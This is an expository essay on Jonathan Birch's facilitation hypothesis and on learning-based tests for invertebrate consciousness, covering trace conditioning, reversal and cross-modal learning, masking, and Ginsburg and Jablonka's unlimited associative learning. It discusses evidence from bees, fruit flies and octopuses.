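# Testing invertebrates for consciousness through learning: the facilitation hypothesis, its evidence and its use on machines

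## Consciousness, learning tests and small brains

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any invertebrate is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be a honeybee, for example. The phrase goes back to Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?". In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2020) compares bats with bees. Most people accept that a bat, being a mammal, has experiences, and struggle only to imagine what echolocation is like. A bee relies on the familiar senses of sight and smell, but its brain is so small and so differently organised that people dispute whether it has any experiences at all. Some researchers defend insect consciousness. Their opponents regard insects as "natural zombies", animals that do many clever things without experiencing anything, and often add that engineers could build a robot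 with the same skills without anybody thinking it conscious.

The usual evidence of consciousness in humans is what people say. For example, an experimenter flashes a word on a screen, asks whether the volunteer saw it, and compares the "yes" trials with the "no" trials. A bee can't answer that question, and researchers can't simply use the physical signs that sometimes replace verbal answers in human studies, such as eye movements and pupil size. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, warn that even if these signs track experience in humans, we can't safely assume they do in other species. Birch turns instead to learning. His facilitation hypothesis is that consciously perceiving a stimulus facilitates a cluster of cognitive abilities, and his three examples are all forms of learning that an experimenter can test without words.

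### Consciousness, wakefulness and response

A state is phenomenally conscious, or conscious for short, if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Tasting sugar and having a toothache are conscious states in this sense, but the circulation of the blood is not. The definition does not require language, a sense of self or reflection on one's own experience. Some authors use "sentience" for the same thing. Others, as Browning and Birch explain, keep that word for the narrower capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, which is usually the capacity at issue in debates about animal welfare law. On these definitions, a bee could in principle smell a flower consciously but be incapable of suffering.

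Being conscious is different from being awake, since a person can have experiences while dreaming and may react to the outside world without having any. Långsjö and colleagues imaged the brains of people coming round from anaesthesia and took opening the eyes on command as a sign that consciousness had returned. Birch objects that it is a sign of responsiveness. Unconscious people sometimes obey simple spoken commands, and someone who is only half awake cannot report whether hearing the command felt like anything.

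Responding usefully to a stimulus is even weaker evidence of consciousness. A paramecium, which is a single cell, backs away from strong salt solution and swims off in another direction. Simple learning is not much stronger evidence. Birch notes that a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid a noxious stimulus after surgeons have disconnected it from the brain, and that the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can also learn to do this. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a paper on fish pain, adds reports of conditioning in sleeping humans and in paramecia. Birch rejects as credulous any direct inference from learned avoidance to a conscious cause. A learning test for consciousness therefore needs to require more than evidence that the animal learned something. These cases do not prove that worms or spinal cords lack experience, and Birch does not claim that they do.

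### One odour, one drop of sugar

The relevant tests are mostly variations on classical conditioning, the kind of learning Ivan Pavlov made famous with dogs and food. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (Giurfa, 2025) describes the version for honeybees. The experimenter fixes a hungry bee in a small holder that leaves only its antennae and mouthparts free to move. When sugar solution touches its antennae, the bee extends its tongue, or proboscis, to drink, a reflex called the proboscis extension response. An odour does not trigger this reflex in an untrained bee, but if the odour comes just before the sugar, the bee learns to associate the two and afterwards extends its proboscis to the odour alone.

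The odour is called the conditioned stimulus (CS), a signal that starts out neutral. The sugar is the unconditioned stimulus (US), an event that matters to the animal without any training. Extending the proboscis to the odour is the conditioned response. The US can also be unpleasant. Most work on fruit flies pairs an odour with electric shock and then lets a group of flies choose between two arms of a T-shaped maze.

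An experimenter can check whether a bee has learned about a particular odour, and is not just excitable after a meal, by also testing it with a new odour. Paoli, Wystrach and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of fast calcium dynamics of honey bee olfactory coding*, tested their bees with both odours an hour after training. When the sugar had begun one or four seconds into the odour, some 70 to 90% of the bees responded to the trained odour and about 40% to the new one, so the response was only partly specific to the trained odour. When the sugar had begun before the odour, responses were few and unspecific.

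Changing the timing gives the first important variation. In delay conditioning the CS is still present when the US arrives. The name is unfortunate, since the two overlap and there is no empty interval between them. In trace conditioning the CS ends first and a gap with no stimulus follows. Paoli and colleagues used both schedules, with five seconds of odour and three seconds of sugar:

| Time from odour onset | 0–4 s | 4–5 s | 5–7 s | 7–10 s |
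|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay conditioning | odour | odour and sugar | sugar | nothing |
| Trace conditioning | odour | odour | nothing | sugar |

Dylla, Galili and colleagues (2013), in *Trace conditioning in insects*, distinguish the CS–US interval from the gap. The interval runs from the start of the odour to the start of the sugar, and lasts four seconds in the upper row and seven in the lower. The gap runs from the end of the odour to the start of the sugar, and only the lower row has one, of two seconds. The gap makes the lower row a trace schedule. If the odour lasted ten seconds and the sugar came in the ninth, the bee would wait longer than in the trace schedule, but it would still be smelling the odour when the sugar arrived. After a gap the odour has gone, so something in the nervous system must have outlasted it for the association to form. Dylla and colleagues call this the stimulus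 trace, which gives trace conditioning its name.

An animal may also learn how long the gap is. Pavlov trained dogs with a whistle followed several minutes later by food, and found that the longer the interval, the later the dogs salivated after the whistle. A dog that salivates at about the right moment has learned roughly when the food will come, as well as that it follows the whistle.

Reversal learning needs a second odour. In *Aversive learning reduces aversive-reinforcer sensitivity in honey bees* (2025), each bee was trained on ordinary discrimination, with four trials in which the odour nonanol came with sugar and four in which hexanal came with nothing, ten minutes apart. To turn this into a reversal test, an experimenter would swap the two, so that hexanal brings sugar and nonanol does not, and count the trials the bee needs before its responses follow the new rule. Serial reversal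 repeats the swap many times. Birch's candidate ability is *rapid* reversal learning, because the bare capacity to relearn seems to need very little brain. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* cites cats without a midbrain or forebrain that slowly learned which of two tones predicted a shock, and then learned the reversal as well.

Cross-modal learning, the last of the three, is learning to associate stimuli from different senses. A bee might learn, for example, that a certain odour goes with a blue light. Taken literally, the definition also covers the basic experiment, because the bee smells the odour and tastes the sugar. Cases in which neither stimulus is a reward are more informative. A related ability is cross-modal recognition, in which an animal that knows an object by one sense, such as touch, can recognise it by another, such as sight.

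### Perception without consciousness

Each of these procedures bears on consciousness only if conscious perception helps with it. To find out whether it helps, researchers need to compare conscious perception with unconscious perception. They can do this in people, who appear to take in a good deal that they do not consciously perceive.

The standard laboratory method is backward masking. The experimenter shows a stimulus very briefly and follows it at once with a second one, the mask, in much the same place. With the right timing, people say they saw only the mask. *What determines the direction of subliminal priming* reports that the first stimulus can still alter how people respond to a later target, including how they categorise it. A widely held explanation of masking is that a vivid percept depends on a loop in which the brain compares incoming signals with stored representations, and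 that the mask interrupts this loop. According to *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, many experiments have found that the brain can still process the meaning of a written word that masks have made completely undetectable.

Clinical cases of blindsight suggest the same thing. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, leaves patients apparently blind in the opposite part of the visual field. Yet they do far better than chance when asked to guess whether something is there or what it is. *A little history goes a long way* traces blindsight research partly to a monkey named Helen. In 1967 Larry Weiskrantz and Nicholas Humphrey reported that she still blinked at and reached for things despite damage to the visual cortex on both sides. It was unclear what, if anything, she experienced, but Weiskrantz could ask human patients.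 He had them press "commentary keys" after each forced guess to indicate whether they had seen the stimulus, so each trial measured both what they could do and what they were aware of.

Both phenomena might be faint conscious perception rather than unconscious perception. A patient who denies seeing may have an experience too faint to call seeing. *The nature of blindsight* describes a disagreement over whether blindsight is perception without consciousness or degraded vision. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) studied a patient, GR, who showed the typical pattern in their first two experiments. Their third suggested that she was relying on conscious but severely degraded vision, though a result from one patient does not settle how to interpret other patients. If supposedly unconscious perception is often just dim conscious perception, an experiment that finds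 better learning with "conscious" stimuli may only have found that people learn better from what they see clearly. Masking studies face the same difficulty, which is why *Visual processing*, an article subtitled "conscious until proven otherwise", argues that accurate measures of perception without awareness should come before any search for its mechanisms.

Another problem with animals is that they cannot tell us whether the mask worked. Browning and Birch do not think this problem is insurmountable. They cite an experiment by Ben-Haim and colleagues that used backward masking to separate two types of visual processing in macaques, although macaques have brains much like our own.

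### Three nervous systems

A honeybee's brain is smaller than a cubic millimetre and contains roughly a million neurons; *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 for a worker. Birch puts the human figure at around 100 billion. In the bee, signals from the antennae pass first through a processing centre called the antennal lobe. From there, some 800 neurons on each side carry them onward, largely to the mushroom bodies. These paired structures receive input from smell, sight, taste and touch, which converges there with reward signals. Paoli and colleagues put the number of the mushroom bodies' intrinsic neurons, the Kenyon cells, at about 185,000 in each half of the brain, or more than a third of all the bee's neurons in total. Only one neuron is so far known to signal a sugar reward. When Martin Hammer stimulated this neuron directly after an odour, instead of giving sugar, bees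 still learned the odour.

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a similar layout on a smaller scale, including mushroom bodies with Kenyon cells. Its brain has about 100,000 neurons and 100 million connections, and *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) maps them neuron by neuron. No such map exists for any brain close to the size of an octopus's.

The octopus has about 500 million neurons, a number more typical of vertebrates such as dogs, and most of them are outside its brain. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, gives 45 to 50 million for the central brain, 120 to 180 million for the two optic lobes and 350 million for the eight arms. These counts are approximate, and *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* (2025) puts about 330 million in the peripheral nervous system. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the main parts, so much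 of the processing has to happen locally. The brain selects an action and the arm works out the details. A freshly severed arm withdraws from a needle, and its suckers can keep grasping for up to three hours. This might show that an arm can respond well enough without any conscious experience. Carls-Diamante suggests a bolder possibility, that an arm might have its own field of consciousness, but she does not present this as a finding.

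None of these animals has a cortex, let alone a neocortex, the part of the human brain that scientists most closely associate with conscious experience. Some critics conclude that invertebrates feel no pain, because they think pain requires a neocortex. Browning and Birch report the usual reply, that very different mechanisms might produce similar experiences and that there is no evidence that only a neocortex can produce them. I find no fault in this reply, but it is incomplete, because someone could use it equally well to defend the claim that a paramecium is conscious. The philosopher Matthias Michel has pressed this objection. Anyone who gives the reply still has to explain why a bee is a better candidate than a single cell, and no agreed theory of consciousness currently explains this. Birch therefore expects anatomy to be of limited use in animals built so differently from humans, and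 relies mainly on what they can learn and the conditions under which they fail to learn.

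## The facilitation hypothesis and the theory-light method

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, published online in 2020 and in print in 2022, Birch argues for a theory-light approach, which makes one general assumption about what conscious perception does for cognition and leaves open what consciousness is. He contrasts it with two other strategies. Theory-heavy researchers apply a full theory of human consciousness to animals. A finished theory could explain why a bee is a better candidate for consciousness than a single cell, but Birch argues that scientists should not wait for one. Theory-neutral researchers argue from a list of similarities between humans and animals, and Birch objects that they try to do without theory altogether.

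### Starting with a finished theory

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended the theory-heavy approach in 1995. He proposed working out a theory of consciousness for humans, the one species whose consciousness nobody doubts, and then seeing which of its features apply to which animals. Birch tries this with two theories.

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars, Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, describes a broadcasting mechanism in the brain. Systems for perception, emotion and memory feed information into a shared workspace, which sends it back to them and on to "consumer" systems for speech, planning, reasoning and decisions. On this theory, a perception becomes conscious when it enters the workspace. There is good evidence for the mechanism, much of it from masking experiments, in which researchers compare people's brain activity when they report a stimulus and when they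 don't.

All this evidence comes from healthy adults who can describe their experiences. On what Birch calls the cautious interpretation, the theory applies only to them and has no implications for bees. On the ambitious interpretation, entering a global workspace makes a perception conscious in any creature, but then we need to know what counts as global. It is unclear whether a human network would still count if it lost its connection to speech, and then its connection to the system for thinking about other people's minds. If any broadcast network is enough, very simple robots are conscious, whereas if the network must reach every system it reaches in humans, no non-human animal is. To set the requirement somewhere in between, we would first have to know which animals and brain-damaged patients are conscious, and we wanted the theory to tell us that.

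Browning and Birch quote Dehaene as saying he would not be surprised to find that all mammals, and probably many birds and fish, had evolved the same sort of workspace. He may be right, but the theory doesn't specify how similar a fish's workspace has to be to ours for the fish to be conscious. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concludes that there is no fact of the matter about which animals are conscious, while Browning and Birch conclude that researchers need a different method.

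Birch's other case is Björn Merker's theory that the midbrain, an ancient region beneath the cortex, is sufficient for experience. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein apply it to insects. They argue that the central complex, which lies between the mushroom bodies, models the moving animal in its surroundings, as part of the midbrain does. This theory does have implications for bees, but the human evidence for it is weak. Merker relied heavily on children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex. He interviewed their carers and analysed thousands of the carers' emails, which described children who turned towards things and seemed to recognise their siblings. But the children cannot report experiences, and they have varying amounts of cortex left. Blindsight also counts against the theory, since patients with an intact midbrain deny seeing anything in the blind field.

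Birch argues that the more useful a sufficient condition for consciousness is for studying animals, the weaker the human evidence for it, and he calls this the *dilemma of demandingness*. A full human workspace is plausibly sufficient for consciousness, and people's reports support this, but no other animal has one. A weaker condition, such as a working midbrain, covers many animals, but researchers can only test it on people who cannot report their experiences. I think the dilemma shows that human evidence alone cannot settle whether other animals are conscious. It does not rule out a theory that also draws on evidence from animals, and Birch hopes his approach will eventually help to build one.

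### Starting with no theory

In *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* (2016), Michael Tye tries to avoid the dilemma by setting aside his own theory of consciousness and relying on a rule he credits to Newton, that the same effect has the same cause. Suppose a harmful stimulus makes a crab behave much as it makes a person behave, and a feeling of pain causes the person's behaviour. Then we may infer that pain causes the crab's behaviour too, unless we have a "defeater", meaning a reason to believe that something incompatible with this explanation is going on in the crab.

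The rule needs this exception because without it we would have to attribute feelings to the rat's disconnected spinal cord, which also learns to avoid harm. But once we allow defeaters, the argument depends on what counts as one. Sceptics count the absence of a cortex. Tye disagrees, citing the same children with hydranencephaly. Birch replies that if this evidence were good enough to show that people can be conscious without a cortex, it would also be good enough to support a theory like Merker's, and nobody would need to stay neutral between theories. Insects are a harder case for Tye because their brains differ from ours throughout and, strictly speaking, have no midbrain either. He can dismiss these differences only if he has some view about which features of a brain matter for consciousness.

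Such a view is a theory, and in one respect it has to be more ambitious than global workspace theory, because it has to include the minimum requirements for consciousness, whereas a workspace theorist needs only a sufficient condition. Birch adds, citing a review by Klein, that a supposedly neutral researcher also needs theory to judge whether two behaviours are similar in the relevant way.

### What the hypothesis claims

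Birch's alternative is to assume very little: "Phenomenally conscious perception of a stimulus facilitates, relative to unconscious perception ..." He means this to hold generally under the actual laws of nature, so imagining a creature that learns everything unconsciously doesn't refute it.

To facilitate an ability is to make it easier. For example, Birch claims that people learn associations between senses faster and more reliably when they consciously perceive the stimuli, but he allows that they might sometimes learn them without conscious perception. One good demonstration of unconscious cross-modal learning would therefore not refute him. In *Consciousness doesn’t do that*, Michel (2026) asks the stricter question of which functions an organism could not perform at all without conscious states. Birch could accept that there are none. But if consciousness only makes the ability easier,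 finding it in a bee is weaker evidence that the bee is conscious, since the bee might be learning the associations unconsciously, though more slowly and less reliably.

The comparison between conscious and unconscious perception has to hold all else fixed, including the stimulus and the difficulty of the task. Comparing a loud tone that people hear with a faint one that they don't would not be a fair test. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, also notes that a conscious perception might help someone learn because it is conscious or because of some other property. Birch needs the first explanation to be true.

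This condition is harder to apply to attention and working memory. If consciousness helps learning by way of attention, equalising attention will remove the effect the experimenter is looking for. But if attention merely tends to accompany consciousness, an experimenter who fails to equalise it will attribute the effects of attention to consciousness. Birch's definition does not settle which of these errors is the concern, and different theories of consciousness imply different answers.

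Birch calls the abilities a "cluster" because he predicts that they will come and go together, depending on whether the subject consciously perceives the stimulus. This should hold within one experiment, as an individual develops and ages, between members of a species, and between species. He is therefore not proposing a single test or a checklist of separate items.

These claims are compatible with a wide range of theories. People who think consciousness depends on the midbrain and people who think it depends on the cortex can both accept that it makes some kinds of learning easier. Birch includes even integrated information theory, which attributes some consciousness to very simple devices such as photodiodes. Its defenders could say that perception helps cognition more when it takes place in the brain region where information is most integrated. But as Gottlieb points out, theorists who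 agree that consciousness facilitates *some* cluster may disagree about what is in it. If only one theory predicted that consciousness helps with trace conditioning, anyone who used trace conditioning as a marker would be relying on that theory.

The hypothesis excludes what Birch calls cognitive epiphenomenalism, the view that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition. On this view, people could do everything with an unconsciously perceived stimulus that they can do with a consciously perceived one, just as quickly and reliably. Birch objects that people can report only the stimuli they consciously perceive, which is hard to explain unless the experience helps to cause the report. A more cautious opponent could accept this but say that consciousness helps only with reporting. Birch answers with experiments suggesting that trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and perhaps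 cross-modal learning depend on awareness in humans, so the strength of his case against this opponent depends on the quality of those experiments.

Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, returns to this dispute in a dialogue. The sceptic argues that scientists should not invoke a cause until they have independent evidence that it exists and can produce the effect, and that nobody has shown this for conscious states. The moderate replies that we know it from our own case. He went back to the Musée d'Orsay this year because he enjoyed it last year, and he says the enjoyment influenced him, rather than some unconscious process going on at the same time. I find this persuasive against the view that experience never causes anything. It helps much less with the learning tests, since nobody can tell by introspection whether hearing a tone consciously helped them to blink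 at the right moment.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Birch built the approach from earlier ideas, which he credits in his notes. The philosopher Colin Allen had proposed trace conditioning as a form of learning linked to consciousness, in a 2004 paper on animal pain and again in a 2013 paper on fish. Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith suggested in 2016 that consciousness might "facilitate" cognition. The emphasis on clusters comes from Shea and Tim Bayne's 2010 work on patients in a vegetative state. These patients pose much the same problem as animals because they cannot report whether they are conscious.

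Shea and Bayne treated consciousness as a natural kind, a view that Shea developed further in 2012. The usual example of a natural kind is gold, whose colour, density and resistance to rust go together because of its atomic structure. People could identify gold by those properties long before anyone knew about atoms. Researchers might likewise identify consciousness by a group of properties that keep turning up together, and find out later what underlies them. Birch acknowledges that his approach is close to this one. Shea and Bayne assume only that consciousness is a natural kind, whereas Birch also assumes that it facilitates cognition, which gives researchers a reason to look at cognitive abilities in particular.

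Like Shea and Bayne, Birch also compares these abilities to the symptoms of a disease. A patient can have a fever and a rash without having measles, but they are evidence of measles, and the evidence gets stronger as more of the typical symptoms appear. In the same way, the abilities are markers of consciousness without being sufficient for it. Since Birch never tries to state a sufficient condition, he avoids the dilemma of demandingness. But he has no test that could confirm consciousness the way a blood test can eventually confirm measles.

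### From humans to bees

In Birch's method, researchers first look for abilities that people exercise better when they consciously perceive a stimulus. Birch offers his three candidates as illustrations and expects the list to grow. Browning and Birch have since added instrumental conditioning, in which a subject learns which of its own actions bring a reward.

The researchers then look for the same abilities in the animal. They won't find verbal report, but they may find much of the rest. They have to check that each ability is of the right kind. The human evidence on trace conditioning, for instance, concerns people who learn how long the gap is and time their blink to match, which Birch calls full trace conditioning. A bee that associates an odour with later sugar, without learning when the sugar will come, shows only partial trace conditioning, which the human experiments do not link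 to consciousness.

Suppose that bees turn out to have all three abilities in the right form. Birch accepts that a reasonable critic would still not be convinced, because bees might do all of these things without experiencing anything. So the next step is to interfere with the bee's perception using a procedure that makes perception unconscious in humans. Birch calls all such procedures masking, including ones that merely distract the subject. If the procedure works in bees as it does in us, the whole cluster should fail, while delay conditioning and learning within one sense survive. Here are the main possible results and the most natural way to read each:

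| Delay conditioning and learning within one sense | Trace conditioning, rapid reversal and cross-modal learning | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| survive | all fail | the pattern that Birch predicts |
| survive | only one fails | the procedure disrupts something specific, such as memory across the gap |
| fail | all fail | the bee did not perceive the stimulus at all, or could not learn |
| survive | all survive | the mask did not work, or these abilities do not depend on consciousness in bees |

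Finally, researchers compare species. If consciousness links the abilities, lineages that evolve one of them should quickly and reliably evolve the others. Birch describes this as a long-term goal. In 2020 he declined to take either side in the debate about bees, partly because nobody had tested whether masking affects the relevant abilities and there was little evidence about how those abilities correlate across species.

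### Is the masking argument circular?

Birch proposes that we could tell whether a mask had worked on a bee by its effect on a cluster of learning abilities. If one masking procedure switches off trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning but leaves simpler abilities intact, this is evidence both that the three abilities involve consciousness and that the procedure makes perception unconscious.

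This reasoning is not viciously circular, even though we seem to trust the mask because of the abilities and the abilities because of the mask. The experiment could easily have failed, as the last three rows of the table show. Similarly, if two untested thermometers agree day after day, their agreement is evidence that both are working, because broken thermometers would probably disagree.

But the thermometers would also agree if a shared design flaw made both respond to air pressure instead of temperature. Similarly, Birch's pattern would be good evidence that something switches the whole cluster on and off. To conclude that it is consciousness, we have to rely on the human experiments, where researchers can check the mask's effect against what people report, and we have to rule out more mundane causes.

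The most obvious alternative explanation is task difficulty: a mask might only weaken the stimulus, so that animals fail the harder tasks first. Birch describes delay conditioning as less demanding than the abilities in the cluster, so this explanation predicts the same result as his. Experimenters could test it by making the delay task harder, for example by using two very similar odours, until bees find it as difficult as the trace task when the stimuli are unmasked. If bees still learn the harder delay task but fail the trace task when the stimuli are masked, difficulty does not explain the result.

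Attention is harder to rule out, because distraction affects it directly and a bee might need to attend to an odour to learn across a gap, whether or not it consciously smells anything. Gottlieb cites evidence that blindsight patients can direct attention to the part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing, and that this improves their performance on tasks there. If attention can occur without consciousness in this way, a result obtained by distraction alone would be ambiguous. Researchers would do better to use several masks that work in different ways and see whether they all produce the same pattern.

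### How much do three markers add?

We can put illustrative numbers on the argument. Suppose that before seeing any evidence we give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that bees are conscious, which is odds of 1 to 9. We then find a marker that is twice as probable if bees are conscious as it is if they are not. This factor of 2 is called the likelihood ratio, and we multiply the odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

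The odds become 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 0.18. Three independent markers of the same strength multiply the original odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, giving odds of 8 to 9 and a probability of about 0.47. None of these numbers comes from data. Someone who started with a probability of 0.001 would still be below 0.01 after all three markers.

"Independent" here means that among conscious animals, having one ability does not make another more likely, and that the same is true among unconscious animals. If consciousness is the only thing that links the abilities, both conditions hold and we can multiply. The abilities can still be correlated across the animal kingdom, as Birch expects them to be.

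But something else may tie them together as well. A good short-term memory circuit, for example, might produce all three abilities without any conscious experience. We should then expect an unconscious animal that shows trace conditioning to show the other two as well. In the extreme case, where the abilities always occur together whether or not the animal is conscious, finding the second and third markers leaves the probability at 0.18. In a milder case, each further ability might turn up in 80% of the conscious animals that had shown the earlier ones, and in 70% of the unconscious animals that had. Each further marker then has a likelihood ratio of only 8/7, and all three together raise the probability to about 0.22.

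There is some reason to think the milder case is closer to the truth than 0.47. Gottlieb points out that in 2020 Birch himself, with Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, attributed a set of abilities that includes trace conditioning to overlapping mechanisms. The overlap would not be a problem if those mechanisms made an animal conscious, as the three suggest they may. But a sceptic will deny that they do, and counting more abilities will not persuade her otherwise.

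A well-controlled masking experiment could provide stronger evidence, because it compares bees with the same memory circuits under different conditions. Suppose the predicted pattern were five times as probable if bees are conscious as if they are not. Observing it would then raise the probability that they are conscious from 0.22 to about 0.59, a larger increase than the second and third markers produced together. The factor of five should be much closer to one if the experimenters haven't controlled for difficulty and attention.

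Gottlieb thinks evidence requires more than a rise in probability. Following Peter Achinstein, he requires that the evidence make the hypothesis sufficiently probable (Achinstein sets the threshold at one half) and that there probably be an explanatory connection between the two. In his example, a man regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. He is almost certainly not pregnant, but the pills are not evidence of this, because they have nothing to do with it. The explanatory requirement fits Birch's claim that consciousness helps to produce the abilities. The threshold seems too strict to me. By that standard, three independent markers that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.47 would not count as evidence, yet a doctor would surely take notice of symptoms that raised the probability of a disease by the same amount.

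### Birch's later work

Browning and Birch restated the method in 2022 and said that trace conditioning alone would not make a strong case for consciousness in honeybees. They added that if researchers found one distinctive kind of processing that helped a bee with all of the abilities in a cluster, it would be a strong candidate for the neural basis of conscious perception in bees.

The same paper notes that masking was developed for perception, especially vision, and has no equivalent for feelings. An experimenter can make a picture invisible to a volunteer, but has no comparable way to let a pain affect the volunteer's brain without being felt. This gap matters for animal welfare because even if the method succeeded completely, it might leave open whether a bee can suffer.

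Most of Birch's other recent work is about what we should do while we remain uncertain. *Animal sentience research* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022), which Birch co-wrote, distinguishes a framework for weighing existing evidence from an agenda for future research. The theory-light method belongs to the research agenda. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) turns to policy. Birch (2025), in *Sentience and the science-policy nexus*, describes the book as about what to do when a decision forces us to draw a pragmatic line between sentient and non-sentient beings.

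According to *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), a blogger's account of the book, Birch places insects above this line, along with octopuses and their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs. He calls them "sentience candidates", animals for which we should consider proportionate precautions. He classes snails and slugs as a priority for investigation, and is frustrated by how little data there is on spiders. A realistic possibility of suffering can justify precautions long before there is a scientific finding, so this classification doesn't mean he now thinks the experiments he asked for in 2020 have succeeded. The experimental work continues separately. In a commentary on the book, Macri and Giurfa, who study honeybees, argue that uncertainty about definitions and methods is a reason to design new experiments. They consider trace conditioning as one possible way to study insect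 consciousness.

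## Rival readings of what animal learning shows

If bees turned out to have all three of Birch's abilities, Birch would count this as some evidence of consciousness, but would want to see how masking affected those abilities before saying more. By contrast, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study how consciousness evolved, think that one rich kind of learning is enough to show that an animal is conscious. Sceptics about insect consciousness reply that a creature could learn all of this without feeling anything. Some philosophers doubt that the question of whether bees are conscious has an answer, or that experiments on learning could find it.

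### Learning as the mark of a transition

Ginsburg and Jablonka modelled their approach on research into the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities that are together enough for it, such as maintaining a boundary, metabolizing and storing information. The chemist Tibor Gánti and others looked for a single property that could not have arisen without systems that had them all. They settled on unlimited heredity, the capacity to form lineages that vary in open-ended ways, as organisms with DNA do. Such a property is called a transition marker because its presence shows that the transition to life is complete.

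Ginsburg and Jablonka's marker for consciousness is unlimited associative learning. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* describes it as learning in which an animal can form a practically limitless number of associations among stimuli and learn a practically limitless number of rewarded actions. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, divide it into five components:

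| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | learning about a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a certain smell |
| Novel stimuli | learning about a signal that triggers no reflex and has no history of reward or punishment |
| Second-order conditioning | learning that an odour predicts sugar, then that a light predicts the odour |
| Trace conditioning | learning that an odour predicts sugar that arrives after the odour has gone |
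| Flexible values | quickly avoiding a good feeding place once a predator has moved in nearby |

Trace conditioning matters to them because it lets an animal learn about things that are no longer present. They also argue that the five components share some mechanisms. To tell two complex patterns apart, for example, an animal has to keep one in working memory while it examines the other, and the same memory could help it learn across a gap in time. *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, a recent restatement of the position, still lists this kind of memory among the things consciousness does for an animal. Of Birch's other two examples, rapid reversal learning is closest to flexible values. Cross-modal learning is one way to learn about a compound, but the theory does not require it, because a compound's features may all belong to one sense.

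A second list, of eight "hallmarks", connects unlimited associative learning to consciousness: broadcasting information widely in the brain, binding features into objects, selective attention, representing the world and one's body, integrating information over time, evaluating things as good or bad, acting with a body, and distinguishing oneself from everything else. Birch and colleagues think most researchers would agree that a living thing with all eight is conscious, even if they disagree about which are necessary. They argue that unlimited associative learning needs all eight. For instance, an animal cannot learn what its actions achieve unless it can tell the changes it causes from those that happen anyway.

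If both steps are right, any organism that evolved this kind of learning is conscious, though an animal without it might be conscious too. On the evidence available in 2020, Ginsburg and Jablonka conjectured that most vertebrates have it, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. Consciousness would then have evolved separately in three lineages. But as far as they and Birch knew, nobody had tested any animal for all the components of this learning together. Researchers had found the components in rats, for example, but in separate experiments, and had never directly tested second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli.

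### How this differs from Birch's claim

Birch published both papers in 2020, and their positions are easy to confuse. The theory-light approach treats learning abilities as evidence of consciousness, without offering a sufficient condition for it. The other paper does offer a sufficient condition, but only for living organisms under the actual laws of nature.

The two positions therefore lead to different predictions about people. The facilitation hypothesis implies that learning is harder when a stimulus is masked. Birch and colleagues predict that people will never show the components of unlimited associative learning with a stimulus they do not consciously perceive. One sound demonstration of unconscious trace conditioning would refute this prediction but not the facilitation hypothesis. Gottlieb cites a possible example, an experiment by Anat Arzi and colleagues in which sleeping people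 acquired trace conditioning, though people sometimes have experiences while asleep.

The positions also imply different standards for bees. Partial trace conditioning, in which the animal does not learn the length of the gap, can count towards unlimited associative learning, but Birch's human evidence concerns a different ability.

### Is this learning really sufficient?

The two steps of the argument fit together poorly. Birch and colleagues say that a longer and more demanding list of hallmarks is more plausibly sufficient for consciousness. Yet when they argue that the learning requires the hallmarks, they claim only that it needs "some basic form" of most of them. A bee may need some basic form of broadcasting to learn about a coloured, scented flower, but it is much less obvious that basic forms of all eight hallmarks are enough for experience. Birch's own dilemma of demandingness applies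 here too, because the version of the list that people would accept as sufficient may be one that no bee satisfies.

Some theorists think even the demanding list is not enough to show consciousness. According to higher-order theories, a perception is conscious only if the subject is also aware of having it. Defenders of these theories would say that an animal could have all eight hallmarks but lack this awareness, and so have no experience. Birch and colleagues admit that their view is incompatible with higher-order theories, but answer that nobody has given convincing evidence that this awareness is necessary.

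Gottlieb extends this criticism to other theories. He reasons that trace conditioning requires attention and working memory, and that holding something in working memory amounts to having it in a global workspace. Trace conditioning is then evidence of consciousness only if having information in a global workspace is. He goes through the theories to see which accept this:

| Theory | What makes a perception conscious | Gottlieb's verdict |
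|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | it enters the workspace | accepts the link |
| Jesse Prinz's theory | attention makes it available to working memory | accepts it, but is a close relative of the workspace theory |
| Hakwan Lau's theory | an internal monitor picks it out | plausibly accepts it |
| Recurrent processing | signals return from later to earlier visual areas | rejects it |
| Higher-order thought | the subject has a thought about being in that state | rejects it |
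| Integrated information | it occurs where the brain integrates most information | doubtful |
| Midbrain | it occurs in the midbrain or an equivalent | rejects it |

Gottlieb concludes that a method built on unlimited associative learning relies on a few theories, although it is presented as neutral between them. His verdicts depend heavily on his requirement that evidence have an explanatory connection with what it supports. He grants that if evidence only had to raise a probability, a wide range of theories might accept the link between this kind of learning and consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* uses a similarly weak standard when it discusses octopuses, treating abilities such as unlimited associative learning as relevant evidence if some reasonable theories credibly link them to consciousness. Gottlieb thinks that this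 might justify precautions, but not a scientific conclusion.

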